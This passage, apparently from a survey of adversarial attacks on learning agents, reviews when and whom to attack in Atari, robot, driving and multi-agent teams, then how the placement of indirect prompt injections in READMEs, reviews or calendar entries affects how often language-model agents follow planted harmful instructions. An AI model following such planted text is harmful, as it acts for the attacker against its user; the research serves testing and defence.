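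But the critical point attack needs much more preparation. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction models on about 20 million frames recorded while the victims were learning, which an outsider would seldom have. For the Atari games, they predicted the console's memory contents instead of the screen, because the ball's position is hard to read from an image. They also had to choose a T(s) for each task. The game's own reward would have been more general, but their predictions of it became inaccurate over several steps.

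Checking every sequence is practical only if N is small. With six possible actions, there are 36 sequences of two forced actions but about 60 million of ten. The rule also attacks as soon as the predicted damage exceeds Δ, so it can use up its budget just before a better opportunity. With only one move of lookahead, it would miss the best attack in Yu and colleagues' three-move game, because the first move does no harm by itself.

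### Learning when to attack

Instead of writing a rule, a researcher can train the attacker by trial and error. Sun and colleagues also tried this, calling it the antagonist attack. At each step, the attacker's network takes the current state and outputs a number p and a wrong action a′. If p is above 0.5 and the attacker has attacks left, it perturbs the observation so that the victim takes a′. The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed:

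r_attacker = −r_victim

This attack needs no danger function or prediction model. It took three steps to defeat the Pong and Breakout agents, one more than the critical point attack. Sun and colleagues also tested it on four simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. The preference rule doesn't directly apply to such actions because it needs a list of actions to compare.

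| Simulated robot | Steps attacked for a large loss of reward |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 5 |

Each step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five steps take about 20. Robots that have to balance may be especially easy to attack this way, since they may not recover from a single fall.

Yu and colleagues separated timing from the choice of perturbation. Their attacker only decides whether to attack, and an existing method supplies the perturbation. The attacker pays a penalty λ for every attack:

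r_attacker = −r_victim − λ × (1 if it attacks, 0 if not)

The paper proves that for a suitable λ, solving this problem gives the best timing for a given budget, but there is no simple way to calculate λ from the budget. In the three-move game, the trained attacker found the best two moves with λ = 1 or 0.1, and never attacked with λ = 10. For larger games, the paper suggests starting with λ equal to the average reward the victim could lose per step.

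Their Atari experiments compare the timing rules unusually fairly, because every rule attacked the same share of steps in the same victim, with the same kind of perturbation. The victims were DQN agents, and each score is an average over ten games. The learned attacker had trained for 200 million frames, as many as the victim.

| Game | Steps attacked | No attack | Random moments | High value | Strong preference | Learned timing |
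|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 104 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 11,057 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

In Pong, −21 is the lowest possible score, so no attack could have done more damage. Across the four games, the preference rule did 58% to 76% as much damage as learned timing. The value rule was much less consistent. It did slightly more damage than the preference rule in Seaquest but hardly any in Pong, where Kos and Song had found it very effective, though they had attacked a different kind of agent and roughly 10% of the frames instead of 4%. Scores also varied widely between plays of the same game, especially in Space Invaders, where the apparent benefit of random attacks is probably due to chance.

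Learned timing had a smaller advantage with less training. After 10 million frames, it was clearly ahead in Pong and Riverraid but only competitive with the simple rules in the other games. In Riverraid, a simple rule was better for budgets below about 20% of steps. A tester who can only do a short training run should therefore try the simple rules as well.

Yu and colleagues also checked which moments the trained attackers had picked. These moments were spread across high and low values, and across strong and weak preferences. So the attackers hadn't just rediscovered one of the existing rules, and those rules would not have picked the same moments even with better thresholds.

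Li and colleagues gave their learned attacker a more complicated reward:

r_attacker = α × (share of attacks that changed the victim's action − share of steps attacked) + (1 − α) × (share of the possible reward that the victim has lost)

The part weighted by α gives the attacker feedback long before the game ends, which can help it learn. But it also rewards changing the victim's action even when the change does no harm. With a large α, the attacker could learn to attack when the victim is easy to fool rather than when a mistake would do serious harm.

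### Driving agents from 2024 to 2026

Recent work on timing has concentrated on driving, where a trip may contain only a few seconds in which a wrong action causes a crash. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, studied a car turning left across oncoming traffic. To avoid the thresholds that earlier rules needed, which have to be tuned by hand for every task, they trained an attacker that sees the car's observation, the action it is about to take and the number of attacks left. They rewarded the attacker for safety violations such as collisions, because minimising the car's own reward may only make the ride uncomfortable. In most cases, the attacker made the car crash more than 90% of the time within three attacks.

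To help the attacker learn, Fan and colleagues ended each practice run as soon as the attacker had used up its attacks. Otherwise, much of the training data would have come from steps where it could no longer do anything. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) points out that a tight budget also makes learning harder because an attacker that may act only a few times per run gets few chances to discover which moments matter. Its solution is to guide the new attacker with knowledge from attackers trained on earlier tasks.

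The same kind of attacker can help train safer driving agents. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a driving agent trains against an attacker that has a limited budget and learns to disturb the agent at critical moments. The budget is limited partly because constant attacks would dominate the agent's training and make learning unstable. The attacker adapts during training too, so the agent doesn't just learn to resist one fixed pattern.

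All these attacks change the content of an observation, whereas *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) only delays it. The victim combines images from a front camera with numerical data about the car's motion and planned route. The attacker replaces one of these inputs with a genuine reading from a few steps earlier, so the two no longer describe the same moment. Systems that combine sensors usually check that the timestamps match, but an attacker who can alter the timestamps can get around this check.

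At each step, Xiong and Chang's attacker decides whether to attack and which of the two inputs to delay. It sees the observation, the action the car would take without an attack and the remaining budget. It gets a reward only if a collision follows soon after an attack. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attacker caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest earlier method they tested, with 17.8% fewer attacks. The attack also worked on a driver built on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Since a delay needs no gradients, the attacker can choose both the timing and the perturbation without access to the victim's internals.

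### Which rules work with black-box access

A black-box attacker can't use every timing rule, because several of them need numbers from inside the victim.

| Timing rule | What the attacker needs to know | Can a black-box attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, every n-th step | The time | Yes |
| High value | The victim's value estimate | Only through a surrogate |
| Strong preference | The probability of each action | If the victim's answers include it, or through a surrogate |
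| Predicted damage | How the surroundings change, and what the victim would do in predicted states | With free queries and plenty of recorded play |
| Learned timing | The results of many practice runs | With free practice |

An attacker that sees only the victim's chosen actions can still estimate the victim's preferences if the victim chooses at random. It can repeat the same observation and count how often each action comes up. After 100 repetitions, the attacker's estimate of a probability of 0.90 would typically be off by about 0.03, which is accurate enough to tell the corridor from the junction. But if the victim always takes its most likely action, as the robot does, every repetition produces the same action and the attacker cannot tell 0.90 from 0.30. Repeating observations is also harder if the victim has a memory.

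The attackers that learn when to attack, in the work of Fan and colleagues and of Xiong and Chang, also need to know what the victim would do without an attack. To find this out before deciding whether to attack, they have to query the victim with the true observation at every step, so learned timing is harder for a black-box attacker than it looks.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, tested how little interference is enough for an attacker who can only query the victim. Each answer contains the probability of every action, so this is black-box access of a generous kind. They measured the victim's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 when there are m actions:

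ζ(s) = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s) / log m

The attacker acts when ζ(s) is below a threshold, that is, when the victim is confident. For the delivery robot, the entropy is 0.31 in the corridor and 0.99 at the junction, so this rule would make the same mistake as the preference rule.

Qu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find perturbations without gradients. It starts with ten random changes to one or a few pixels, keeps the best, combines and mutates them, and repeats. It scores each candidate by subtracting the probability of the original action from that of the best alternative. The search stops when the score is positive, which means the victim's most likely action has changed, or after 400 tries on a frame. Starting from the perturbation that worked on the previous attacked frame often made the search much faster, and sometimes that perturbation worked unchanged.

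The experiments tested agents trained by four methods on six Atari games. The most striking result was in Breakout, where changing one pixel out of 7,056 in about six frames per game cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. A normal game averaged about 535 frames, so the attacker interfered with about 1% of them. An agent trained with another method, PPO, also lost much of its score, but only after attacks on 27 frames. The attack on the DQN agent would take fewer than 3,000 queries per game, with one query per frame to measure the entropy and at most 400 for each attacked frame. During a live game, the attacker would also need a way to send these queries without the victim acting on them.

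The percentage of frames attacked can be misleading when an attack shortens the game. Qu and colleagues found that attacking more frames made games shorter, because the agent lost its lives sooner. Six attacks are about 1% of 535 frames but 6% of 100. A rule that ends the game quickly can seem to use a larger budget than one that does less harm, so the number of attacks is often the fairer measure.

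An attacker without access to the agent's probabilities can calculate the timing scores on a surrogate. Yu and colleagues used a second DQN agent, trained on the same game from a different random start, both to time the attacks and to create the perturbations. Learned timing still worked well in Pong, where attacks on 3.1% of steps lowered the score from 18.4 to −17.2. In Riverraid, attacks on 43% of steps lowered the score only from 11,057 to 9,891. With white-box access and the same amount of training, attacks on 35% of steps had lowered the Riverraid score to 407.

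When the attacker used a surrogate, no timing rule clearly beat random timing in the three games other than Pong. Yu and colleagues conclude that the important moments don't transfer easily from one agent to another. But they also suspect that many of the perturbations failed to fool the victim, in which case even perfect timing would have helped little. A tester could separate the two explanations by timing the attacks with the surrogate and creating the perturbations with the victim's own weights.

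## Experiments on which agents in a team to attack

An attacker facing a team has to decide which agents to attack as well as when. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who takes over a fixed group of agents at the start of a run and trains them to do as much harm as possible. A team of 64 agents contains about 4.4 billion groups of eight, and training each group takes several hours. If each took three hours, trying every group would take about 1.5 million years.

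### Why choosing a group is NP-hard

As with schedules, a large number of options doesn't prove that a problem is hard, so Li and colleagues use a reduction from maximum coverage, a standard NP-hard problem. In maximum coverage, the goal is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain the most elements, counting each element only once even if it appears in several of the chosen sets.

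The reduction turns each set into an agent. The team earns one point for every element, and an attacker who takes over an agent wipes out all the elements in that agent's set. If U is the full list of elements, the team's score is

(number of elements in U) − (number of elements in at least one chosen set).

The k agents whose loss hurts the team most therefore correspond to the k sets that cover the most elements. An efficient method for finding these agents in every team would also solve maximum coverage efficiently.

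The attacker in this proof knows every set, the agents need no memory, and the captured agents have nothing to learn, so all the difficulty comes from the overlaps between agents. McMahan and colleagues' efficient method for attacking a memoryless victim doesn't help, because its running time grows with the number of manipulations available to the attacker, and here every group of k agents is a separate manipulation.

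### The greedy rule and its guarantee

The obvious shortcut is to choose agents one at a time, each time picking the agent that adds the most damage. Suppose an attacker can hijack two of three warehouse robots, and each hijacked robot blocks every aisle it uses.

| Robot | Aisles it can block |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

The greedy rule picks A first because A blocks four aisles. Adding B or C then blocks only one more, for a total of five. The best pair is B and C, which block all six, so the rule's regret is one aisle.

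Greedy choice differs from a plain ranking, which scores every agent once and takes the top k. Suppose ten robots all use the same four aisles, ten others each use three aisles of their own, and the attacker can hijack ten robots. A plain ranking picks the first ten and blocks four aisles. The greedy rule picks only one of them, because the other nine would then add nothing, and picks nine from the second group. This blocks 31 aisles, the most possible with ten robots.

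For maximum coverage, the greedy rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best result, or about 63%. The proof is short. Let M be the number of aisles that the best k robots block. Whatever the greedy rule has blocked so far, adding all k of those robots would bring the total to at least M. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k or more of the remaining gap, and the greedy rule's next pick does at least as well. After k picks, the gap is at most

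(1 − 1/k)ᵏ × M.

The rule gets at least 75% of the best result with two picks and at least 65% with ten. This guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of picks k grows. In the example, the rule got 83%. Uriel Feige proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e for maximum coverage is NP-hard.

The same guarantee holds for other kinds of damage if adding an agent never reduces the damage and the damage has diminishing returns. Let f(G) be the damage from attacking group G, with no damage from attacking nobody. Diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity, means that for any group G, any larger group H that contains it, and any agent i outside H,

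f(G with i) − f(G) ≥ f(H with i) − f(H).

This condition means that an agent adds no more damage to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. Coverage satisfies it because the larger group has already blocked at least as many of the new robot's aisles. The proof uses the condition in the step about the remaining gap. If the k best robots would close the gap together, their separate contributions must add up to at least the size of the gap.

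### When teammates cover for each other

Members of a good team back each other up, which can break the condition. Suppose a team has two medics, a scout and a guard. Losing the scout lowers the team's score by 3 points, and losing the guard lowers it by 2. Losing one medic does no damage, because the other treats everyone, but losing both lowers the score by 10. A greedy attacker with two choices takes the scout and the guard and does 5 points of damage, half of what was possible. If losing both medics did 1,000 points of damage instead, the greedy attacker would still do 5, so the greedy rule can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible damage. The attacks at steps 5 and 6 of the 10-step game were like the attacks on the two medics, since neither did any harm without the other.

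Some results from Li and colleagues suggest that damage does not always have diminishing returns in large teams. Their Battle task simulates a fight between two teams of equal size. If damage had diminishing returns, each agent added to a randomly chosen group would, on average, do no more extra damage than the one before. In battles with 144 agents on the attacked team, going from 18 randomly chosen attackers to 36 lowered the team's score by about 27 points per added attacker, and going from 36 to 72 lowered it by about 57 points per added attacker. This rules out diminishing returns in these battles, unless training happened to work much better for the larger group. With 64 agents on the team, the damage per added attacker fell from 25 points to 16, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

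Teamwork can also have the opposite effect. In some of the food-gathering tasks used by Andam and colleagues, the agents can collect food only if they all act on it at once, so an attacker who completely disabled one agent would gain nothing by disabling a second. A tester therefore can't assume the greedy guarantee holds for a team without knowing how its members depend on each other.

### Estimating damage without training an attacker

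Even the greedy rule is slow if each measurement requires training a new attacker. Choosing 8 agents out of 64 would take 484 measurements, or about two months at three hours each. Li and colleagues instead use 100 recorded runs of the team under normal conditions to estimate the damage.

Their teams are too large for each agent to track every other agent, so each one responds to the average state of the team, a simplification called a mean field. The method first learns Q-values from the recordings. It then learns a pessimistic value for each agent by subtracting a penalty at every step:

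penalty = (ε + ξ + εξ) × (size of the agent's Q-values)

Here ε is 1 if the attacker fully controls the agent and 0 if not, and ξ is the share of the team under attack. With 10 of 100 agents under attack, the multiplier is 0.1 for an agent the attacker doesn't control and 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 for one it fully controls. An agent with a lot of reward at stake has larger Q-values, so taking control of it lowers the estimate more.

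The attacker then adds agents to the group one at a time. Each candidate's score is how much the estimated value, averaged over the whole team, falls when that agent joins. One version of the method picks the agent with the highest score each time. Another trains a network by trial and error to choose the whole sequence, so it can pick an agent with a lower score now if that leads to a higher total later. Only the final group needs a fully trained attacker.

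The researchers checked the estimates against the results of real trained attacks. The correlation was 0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in Taxi, a task in which taxis spread out to meet demand. But the estimate uses only the number of captured teammates, not their identities. For a group of a given size, the estimated total is therefore a sum of one score per agent, and sorting the agents by score once would find the group with the highest estimate. Such a sum can't represent a case where capturing two medics matters only if both are captured. Li and colleagues prove that their way of splitting the problem preserves the optimal group, but the proof treats the Q-values learned from normal play as fixed.

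### Seventeen wins in eighteen tasks

The experiments covered Battle, Taxi and a flock of simulated birds that follow fixed rules, with 50 to 400 agents and 4 to 200 attackers. Li and colleagues compared their method with five others:

- random choice;
- degree centrality, which picks the agents that can see the most teammates;
- a two-level learner, which gets a reward only after it has chosen a whole group and trained its attack;
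- PIANO, which learns to pick influential members of a network;
- RTCA, which improves groups by differential evolution, a method that repeatedly combines and alters good candidates.

The greedy and learned versions each did more damage than all five in 17 of the 18 tasks. The exception was Taxi with 100 agents and 16 attackers. The following scores are averages over five repeats, and lower scores mean more damage.

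| Task | Random choice | Best of the five other methods | Greedy version | Learned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 8 of 64 agents | 298 | 295 | 288 | 282 |
| Battle, 32 of 64 agents | −153 | −198 | −214 | −930 |
| Battle, 72 of 144 agents | −1,809 | −2,354 | −2,580 | −2,838 |
| Taxi, 16 of 100 agents | 172 | 141 | 154 | 187 |

The learned version's advantage over random choice varied greatly. With 8 attackers in the smaller battle, it was only 17 points, while the random results had a standard deviation of 77. With 32 attackers, it was 777 points. In Taxi, the exception, the learned version did less damage than random choice.

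Degree centrality did poorly in Battle because the agents with the most neighbours stand in the middle of the crowd, while those at the front do the fighting. The estimated values were highest for agents near the enemy in Battle and near the busy centre of the map in Taxi. They also showed that a captured taxi mainly hurt the taxis that had to pass it on their way to the centre.

The learned version beat the greedy one in 10 of the 18 tasks, which tested each of six teams against a small, a medium and a large number of attackers. Li and colleagues explain that greedy choice works well with few attackers and weak interactions between agents, while learning takes more account of how agents affect each other. Their results only partly support this, because the learned version's advantage didn't grow steadily with the number of attackers. It won for four teams with the small number, two with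 the medium number and four with the large number.

The optimal group of agents to attack isn't known for any of the 18 tasks, so these comparisons can't show how much more damage attacking that group would do than the best method did. The method works without the agents' weights, but it needs recordings of every agent's states and actions and the team's rewards, as well as the ability to take control of agents. A team's owner is much more likely to have all this than an outsider.

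### Attacking the most predictable agents

Andam and colleagues choose agents without using actions or rewards. The network that predicts each agent's observation in their observation-only attack, called Misalign, also supplies a ranking rule. For each agent i, the attacker calculates the squared error

‖ predicted observation of i − true observation of i ‖²

and attacks the m agents with the smallest errors. The reasoning is that a predictable agent sees what its teammates also see, and the team relies on such shared information to coordinate. If two robots have to catch the same moving target, for example, an error in one robot's view of the target may send them to different places.

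Their blind attack, called Hadamard, adds fixed patterns instead. For four agents that each observe four numbers, the patterns could be:

| Agent | Change to the four numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | +ε, +ε, +ε, +ε |
| 2 | +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε |
| 3 | +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε |
| 4 | +ε, −ε, −ε, +ε |

The four changes are perpendicular to each other, because multiplying the matching entries of any two rows and adding the results gives zero. Each change also uses the full permitted strength ε. The construction works for lengths that are powers of two, so if an agent observes 15 numbers, as in the smaller food-gathering tasks, the attack changes only 8 of them.

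When the attacker disturbed every agent, the blind attack matched or outperformed Misalign in the food-gathering tasks where agents could see only part of the grid, and did slightly better in the warehouse tasks where robots had the narrowest view. The agents' observations overlap little in these tasks, so the prediction network has little to learn from. Misalign became more effective in the warehouse as the robots' field of view grew.

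In several tasks, the blind attack did more damage than Misalign when the attacker could disturb the full team, but Misalign did more damage when the attacker could disturb only some of the agents. Misalign remained strong as long as the attacker could disturb at least half the team.

Two things differed between the attacks in that comparison. Misalign used its ranking to choose agents, while the blind attack chose them at random, and the perturbations themselves were also different. Andam and colleagues separated the two by applying the blind patterns to the agents that the ranking picked. The extra damage compared with random choice, in percentage points of the team's normal score, was as follows:

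| Tasks | Average extra damage | Largest extra damage | Cases where random choice did more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food gathering | 11.5 | 57.7 | 4 of 36 |
| Warehouse | 6.2 | 19.2 | 3 of 18 |
| StarCraft | 6.3 | 22.3 | 7 of 30 |

The ranking therefore accounts for at least part of the reversal. It has no effect when the attacker disturbs every agent, since there is no choice to make. Choosing by rank was also fairly low-risk, since random choice never beat it by more than about 4 points. But a third of the ranking's total benefit in food gathering came from a single set-up, in which the attacker disturbed two of three agents that had to collect food together. When the attacker disturbed only one agent in the same task, the ranking added less than 4 points.

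The score also leaves out some of the harm. Andam and colleagues measured how long the food-gathering teams took when Misalign attacked every agent. In one task, a run took up to 286% longer than normal, so a real robot team would use more time and energy even if it finished the job. At low attack strengths, a few tasks ended slightly sooner than normal.

### Choosing a new victim at every step

The attackers so far keep the same group of victims throughout. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, presents AdapAM, which disturbs one agent at a time but can choose a different one at every step. One network uses the state to pick the victim, and a second picks the action the attack tries to make it take. With eight agents and 14 actions, this replaces one choice among 112 pairs with a choice among 8 and then a choice among 14. Both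 networks learn by trial and error, and their reward is the negative of the team's reward.

The attacker uses a surrogate of each agent to calculate the smallest change to the victim's observation that makes the victim take the chosen action. Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting because the attacker never sees the agents' networks. However, the attacker trains in the environment and can override the victims' actions during training.

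The researchers compared AdapAM with four attacks in eight tasks, disturbing the team at every step. The results for two StarCraft maps show the pattern:

| Attack | Win rate, 8 agents | Win rate, 27 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% |
| AdapAM, one agent chosen at each step | 0% | 28% |
| Random perturbations of all agents | 6% | 23% |
| Agents chosen by an evolutionary search | 17% | 31% |
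| Direct control of one fixed agent | 25% | 39% |
| Perturbation of one fixed agent | 32% | 47% |

AdapAM did more damage than the attacks on a fixed agent in all eight tasks, even though one of those attacks controls its agent's actions directly. The attack on the whole team was stronger than AdapAM on the map with 27 agents and on another large StarCraft map, but it was also much easier to notice. On the 27-agent map, a detector of abnormal actions scored 0.91 out of 1 against the attack on the whole team and 0.36 against AdapAM.

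These results don't show how much choosing the victim well contributes, because the competing attacks also use different perturbations and none of the four picks a single victim at random at every step. Comparing AdapAM with an attack that picks victims this way, but chooses and induces harmful actions as AdapAM does, would measure that contribution.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets one agent and then the teammates likely to help it. In StarCraft, for example, a teammate may heal the attacked agent or move to protect it. The Wolfpack attack makes one agent act badly for one step, then forces bad actions on a group of likely helpers for the next three steps.

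It picks the first victim at random and ranks the rest. To predict who will help, it calculates how each teammate's Q-values would change if the team learned from the loss that the first attack caused. It turns the old and new Q-values into action probabilities p and q, and scores each teammate by the difference between them:

Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Suppose two teammates each choose between two actions with equal probability before the attack. If one shifts to 90% and 10%, its score is 0.51, and if the other shifts to 55% and 45%, its score is 0.005. The attack would target the first teammate.

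A planner decides when to start the four-step attack. For each possible start within a window of 20 steps, it uses a model of the game to predict how much the team's estimated value would fall over the full attack. It then chooses a start at random, weighted towards larger falls so that, with the standard setting, a predicted fall one unit larger makes a start about seven times as likely. Unlike the critical point attack on single agents, which forced one agent's actions, the planner accounts for the later attacks on other agents.

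Lee and colleagues tested the attack on six StarCraft maps against teams trained with QMIX, a standard method. The random attack chose its steps, agents and actions at random. Each evolved attacker targeted one agent at a time.

| Map | No attack | Random attack | Evolved single-agent attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
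| 8 marines | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| Average of all six maps | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |

On the map with eight marines, Wolfpack cut the team's win rate from 97.6% to 11.4% by interfering at four steps. But the budget limits only the number of steps, and Wolfpack can attack several agents in one step. On this map it attacks one agent for one step and three agents for three steps, which makes ten forced actions, while a single-agent attacker gets four. Some of its advantage over the evolved attackers may come from those extra actions. The first two maps allow a fairer comparison, because Wolfpack attacks only one helper there. It was far stronger than the single-agent attackers on one of them and weaker on the other.

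The researchers also replaced parts of the attack with simpler choices on two maps. The attack did less damage when it started at random steps, when it targeted the agents nearest to the first victim instead of the likely helpers, and when it chose both the helpers and the steps at random. Choosing as first victim the agent whose worst action would most reduce the team's value made the attack only slightly stronger than a random pick, and only in some cases.

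Wolfpack uses the team's own value functions, so an outsider would have to estimate them with a surrogate. The team's owner can run the attack directly, for testing and training. A team trained against evolved single-agent attackers won 87.5% of its games under that kind of attack but only 59.1% under Wolfpack, while a team trained against Wolfpack won more than 93% under either.

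## Tests of where and when language-model agents can be misled

A language-model agent receives nearly everything as text, including the user's request, the web pages it opens and the output of its tools (for example, programs that search a mailbox or make a payment). In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read while working for somebody else. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives emails, websites and code repositories as examples. An agent that follows the planted instructions may leak the user's data or run malicious code.

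An attacker can mislead a language-model agent by writing a review, sending an email or editing a shared file, without access to the agent's weights and perhaps without ever exchanging a message with it. The attacker has to choose a wording and a place, and the place largely determines the timing, because planted text has no effect until the agent opens it. Attackers of game-playing agents could change the timing alone, but moving an instruction to another file usually changes both where and when the agent reads it, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

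### Too many attacks to try

A tester can try every place to put an instruction if there are only a few dozen, but even a short instruction can be worded in far too many ways to try them all. Attacks with several steps can also have too many combinations to try, even when the steps come from a fixed list. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has a library of 1,986 moves, each made against an agent in one of 349 simulated environments. Some moves gather information, some plant a change for later use, and about two-thirds try to do damage directly. There are 1,986¹⁰, or about 10³³, sequences of ten moves, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. DREAM's attacker sends its requests straight to the agent instead of hiding them in documents, but planning a long injection attack involves the same kind of search.

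DREAM first uses a text search to narrow the library to 20 or 30 blocks that fit what the attacker knows so far. It then picks the block with the highest score, a weighted sum of three things:

- how well the block has worked in earlier tests, and how much harm it did;
- the share of the information it needs that the attacker already has;
- a bonus for progress, such as entering a new environment or gaining new permissions.

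If a block needs a customer number and a password, and the attacker has found only the number, the second item is 0.5. A ten-step attack with 25 candidates per step requires about 250 scores, plus more whenever a step fails and the search goes back to try another branch. The bonus matters because an early step may do no harm but make later harm possible, like the first move in Yu and colleagues' three-move game.

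Across 12 agents, the share of attack steps that succeeded ranged from 24% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% against Qwen3-235B. The average severity score rose from about 1.5 for one-step attacks to more than 10 for five-step attacks. This is partly because an attack's score is the sum of its steps' scores, with later steps discounted. Lu and colleagues also cut each failed attack back to its longest successful part, so the five-step group contains only attacks in which every step succeeded.

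The main experiments varied the language model that plans the attack but kept the same scoring rule, so they don't measure how much the rule contributes. The rule's regret is also unknown, because nobody knows which of the 10³³ sequences is the most harmful.

### The same instruction in different places

Measuring the effect of location requires keeping the wording of the injected text fixed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where You Inject Matters*, using three testbeds with 36 locations in total.

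| Testbed | User tasks | Harmful goals | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 7 | 19 files |
| Tool use | 10 | 12 | 13 texts, such as reviews, emails and calendar entries |
| Office work | 10 | 5 | 4 applications, such as Slack and GitHub |

The researchers joined short tasks into longer ones so that the agent had reason to open many files or applications. They planted the instruction in one location at a time, at the start, middle or end of its text. A program checked whether the agent carried out the harmful goal.

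In the coding testbed, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a documentation file (a README, which introduces a project, or a TODO list) as when it was in a code or data file. The following figures show how often the agent complied after reading the instruction, for four of the seven goals.

| Location | List all project files | Add a database query that is open to attack | Copy the system's account file | Write a biased selection function |
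|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

Most of the difference comes from the first two goals. For the biased function, instructions in code files worked better than those in documentation. For the three goals not shown, the agent complied at most 2% of the time, wherever the instruction was placed. Placement therefore made a large difference only for instructions that the agent was fairly likely to follow.

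Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, because the agent behaves as if it trusted some parts of its surroundings more than others. For example, when they added the same text to the user's own request, GPT-5.4 wrote the biased function every time. They measured only behaviour and don't claim to have found anything like trust inside the model.

The wording of the user tasks may have strengthened the effect. Every coding task began with a request to look through the project, including any documentation, for context. That request gave the agent a reason to take a README seriously, and the agent might have given it less weight if the user had asked only for a bug fix.

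### Reading an instruction and following it

Guo and colleagues' percentages leave out runs in which the agent never read the planted text. An attacker cares about the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent follows it once read)

An attack's success can depend heavily on how often the agent opens the file containing the attacker's instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, but opened code and data files in 77% to 88%. Suppose it opened documentation in 5% of runs and followed 90% of the instructions it read there, and opened code files in 80% of runs and followed 60%. An attacker would then succeed 4.5% of the time through documentation and 48% through code, even though the agent was more likely to follow instructions it read in documentation.

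The most effective places also differed between agents. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-4o was most easily misled by web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by shared documents and calendar entries. Documentation worked better than code or data files against GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6. A ranking of places from one agent may therefore not hold for another, just as the best moments to attack one Atari agent didn't carry over reliably to a second.

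GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the fixed instruction in at most 2.6% of cases in any testbed, which leaves little variation between places to measure. But a low rate for one wording doesn't show that an agent is safe. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-5.4 followed the fixed instruction only 0.3% of the time, but an attacker that had learned its wording against GPT-4o succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 10 of 30 test cases. Three standard wordings in the same places failed every time.

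### Ranking the places

Guo and colleagues turned the tool-use results into a simple ranking rule. They averaged the success rates against GPT-4o for each kind of place on a set of training cases, which gave this order:

1. web pages
2. local files
3. reviews
4. calendar entries
5. payment descriptions
6. shared documents
7. email bodies

The attacker picks the highest-ranked kind of place that the task offers and puts the instruction at the end of the text there. This rule does not depend on the harmful goal or anything else about the task. The researchers tested it on goals and user tasks that were not in the training cases.

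| Wording | Place | Success with new goals | Success with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Fixed | Ranked | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Learned | Ranked | 62.7% | 81.8% |

With new tasks, the ranking nearly doubled the success rate, and learning the wording added less than 5 percentage points. With new goals, the ranking added only 9 percentage points, and learning the wording added 28.

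They also trained a small language model as an attacker that chooses the place as well as the wording. They first trained it on the wording alone, using the ranking to select the places, and then trained it to choose both. It scored 21 to 25 points higher on new goals and 5 to 48 points higher on new tasks than an attacker that also chose its own places but had been trained only on the wording. The extra training may also have improved the wording, which could account for some of the gain.

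The two-stage learner's gain disappears in most comparisons with the attacker that used the fixed ranking. The researchers trained each attacker with four versions of the reward and tested it on new goals and on new tasks, for a total of eight comparisons. The attacker that used the ranking did better in five, equally well in one and worse in two. A tester who has already measured which places work may therefore gain little by training a model to choose them.

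Asking an advanced model to choose where to place the attack didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.4 saw each task and ranked the possible places, while the wording stayed fixed. With one attempt per case in the tool-use testbed, its choices succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the fixed ranking. The two were about equal in coding, and GPT-5.4 did better in office work for some numbers of attempts. Its general knowledge about files and websites was a poor substitute for measurements on the victim.

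With the wording fixed, the tool-use testbed has at most 13 × 3 = 39 placements per case, so Guo and colleagues could try them all and compare each rule with the best placement. The comparison gives each rule's regret for that wording, up to the randomness in the agent's behaviour. It doesn't give the regret against the best combination of wording and placement, which nobody can find by trying every combination.

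### Early in the task, late in the reply

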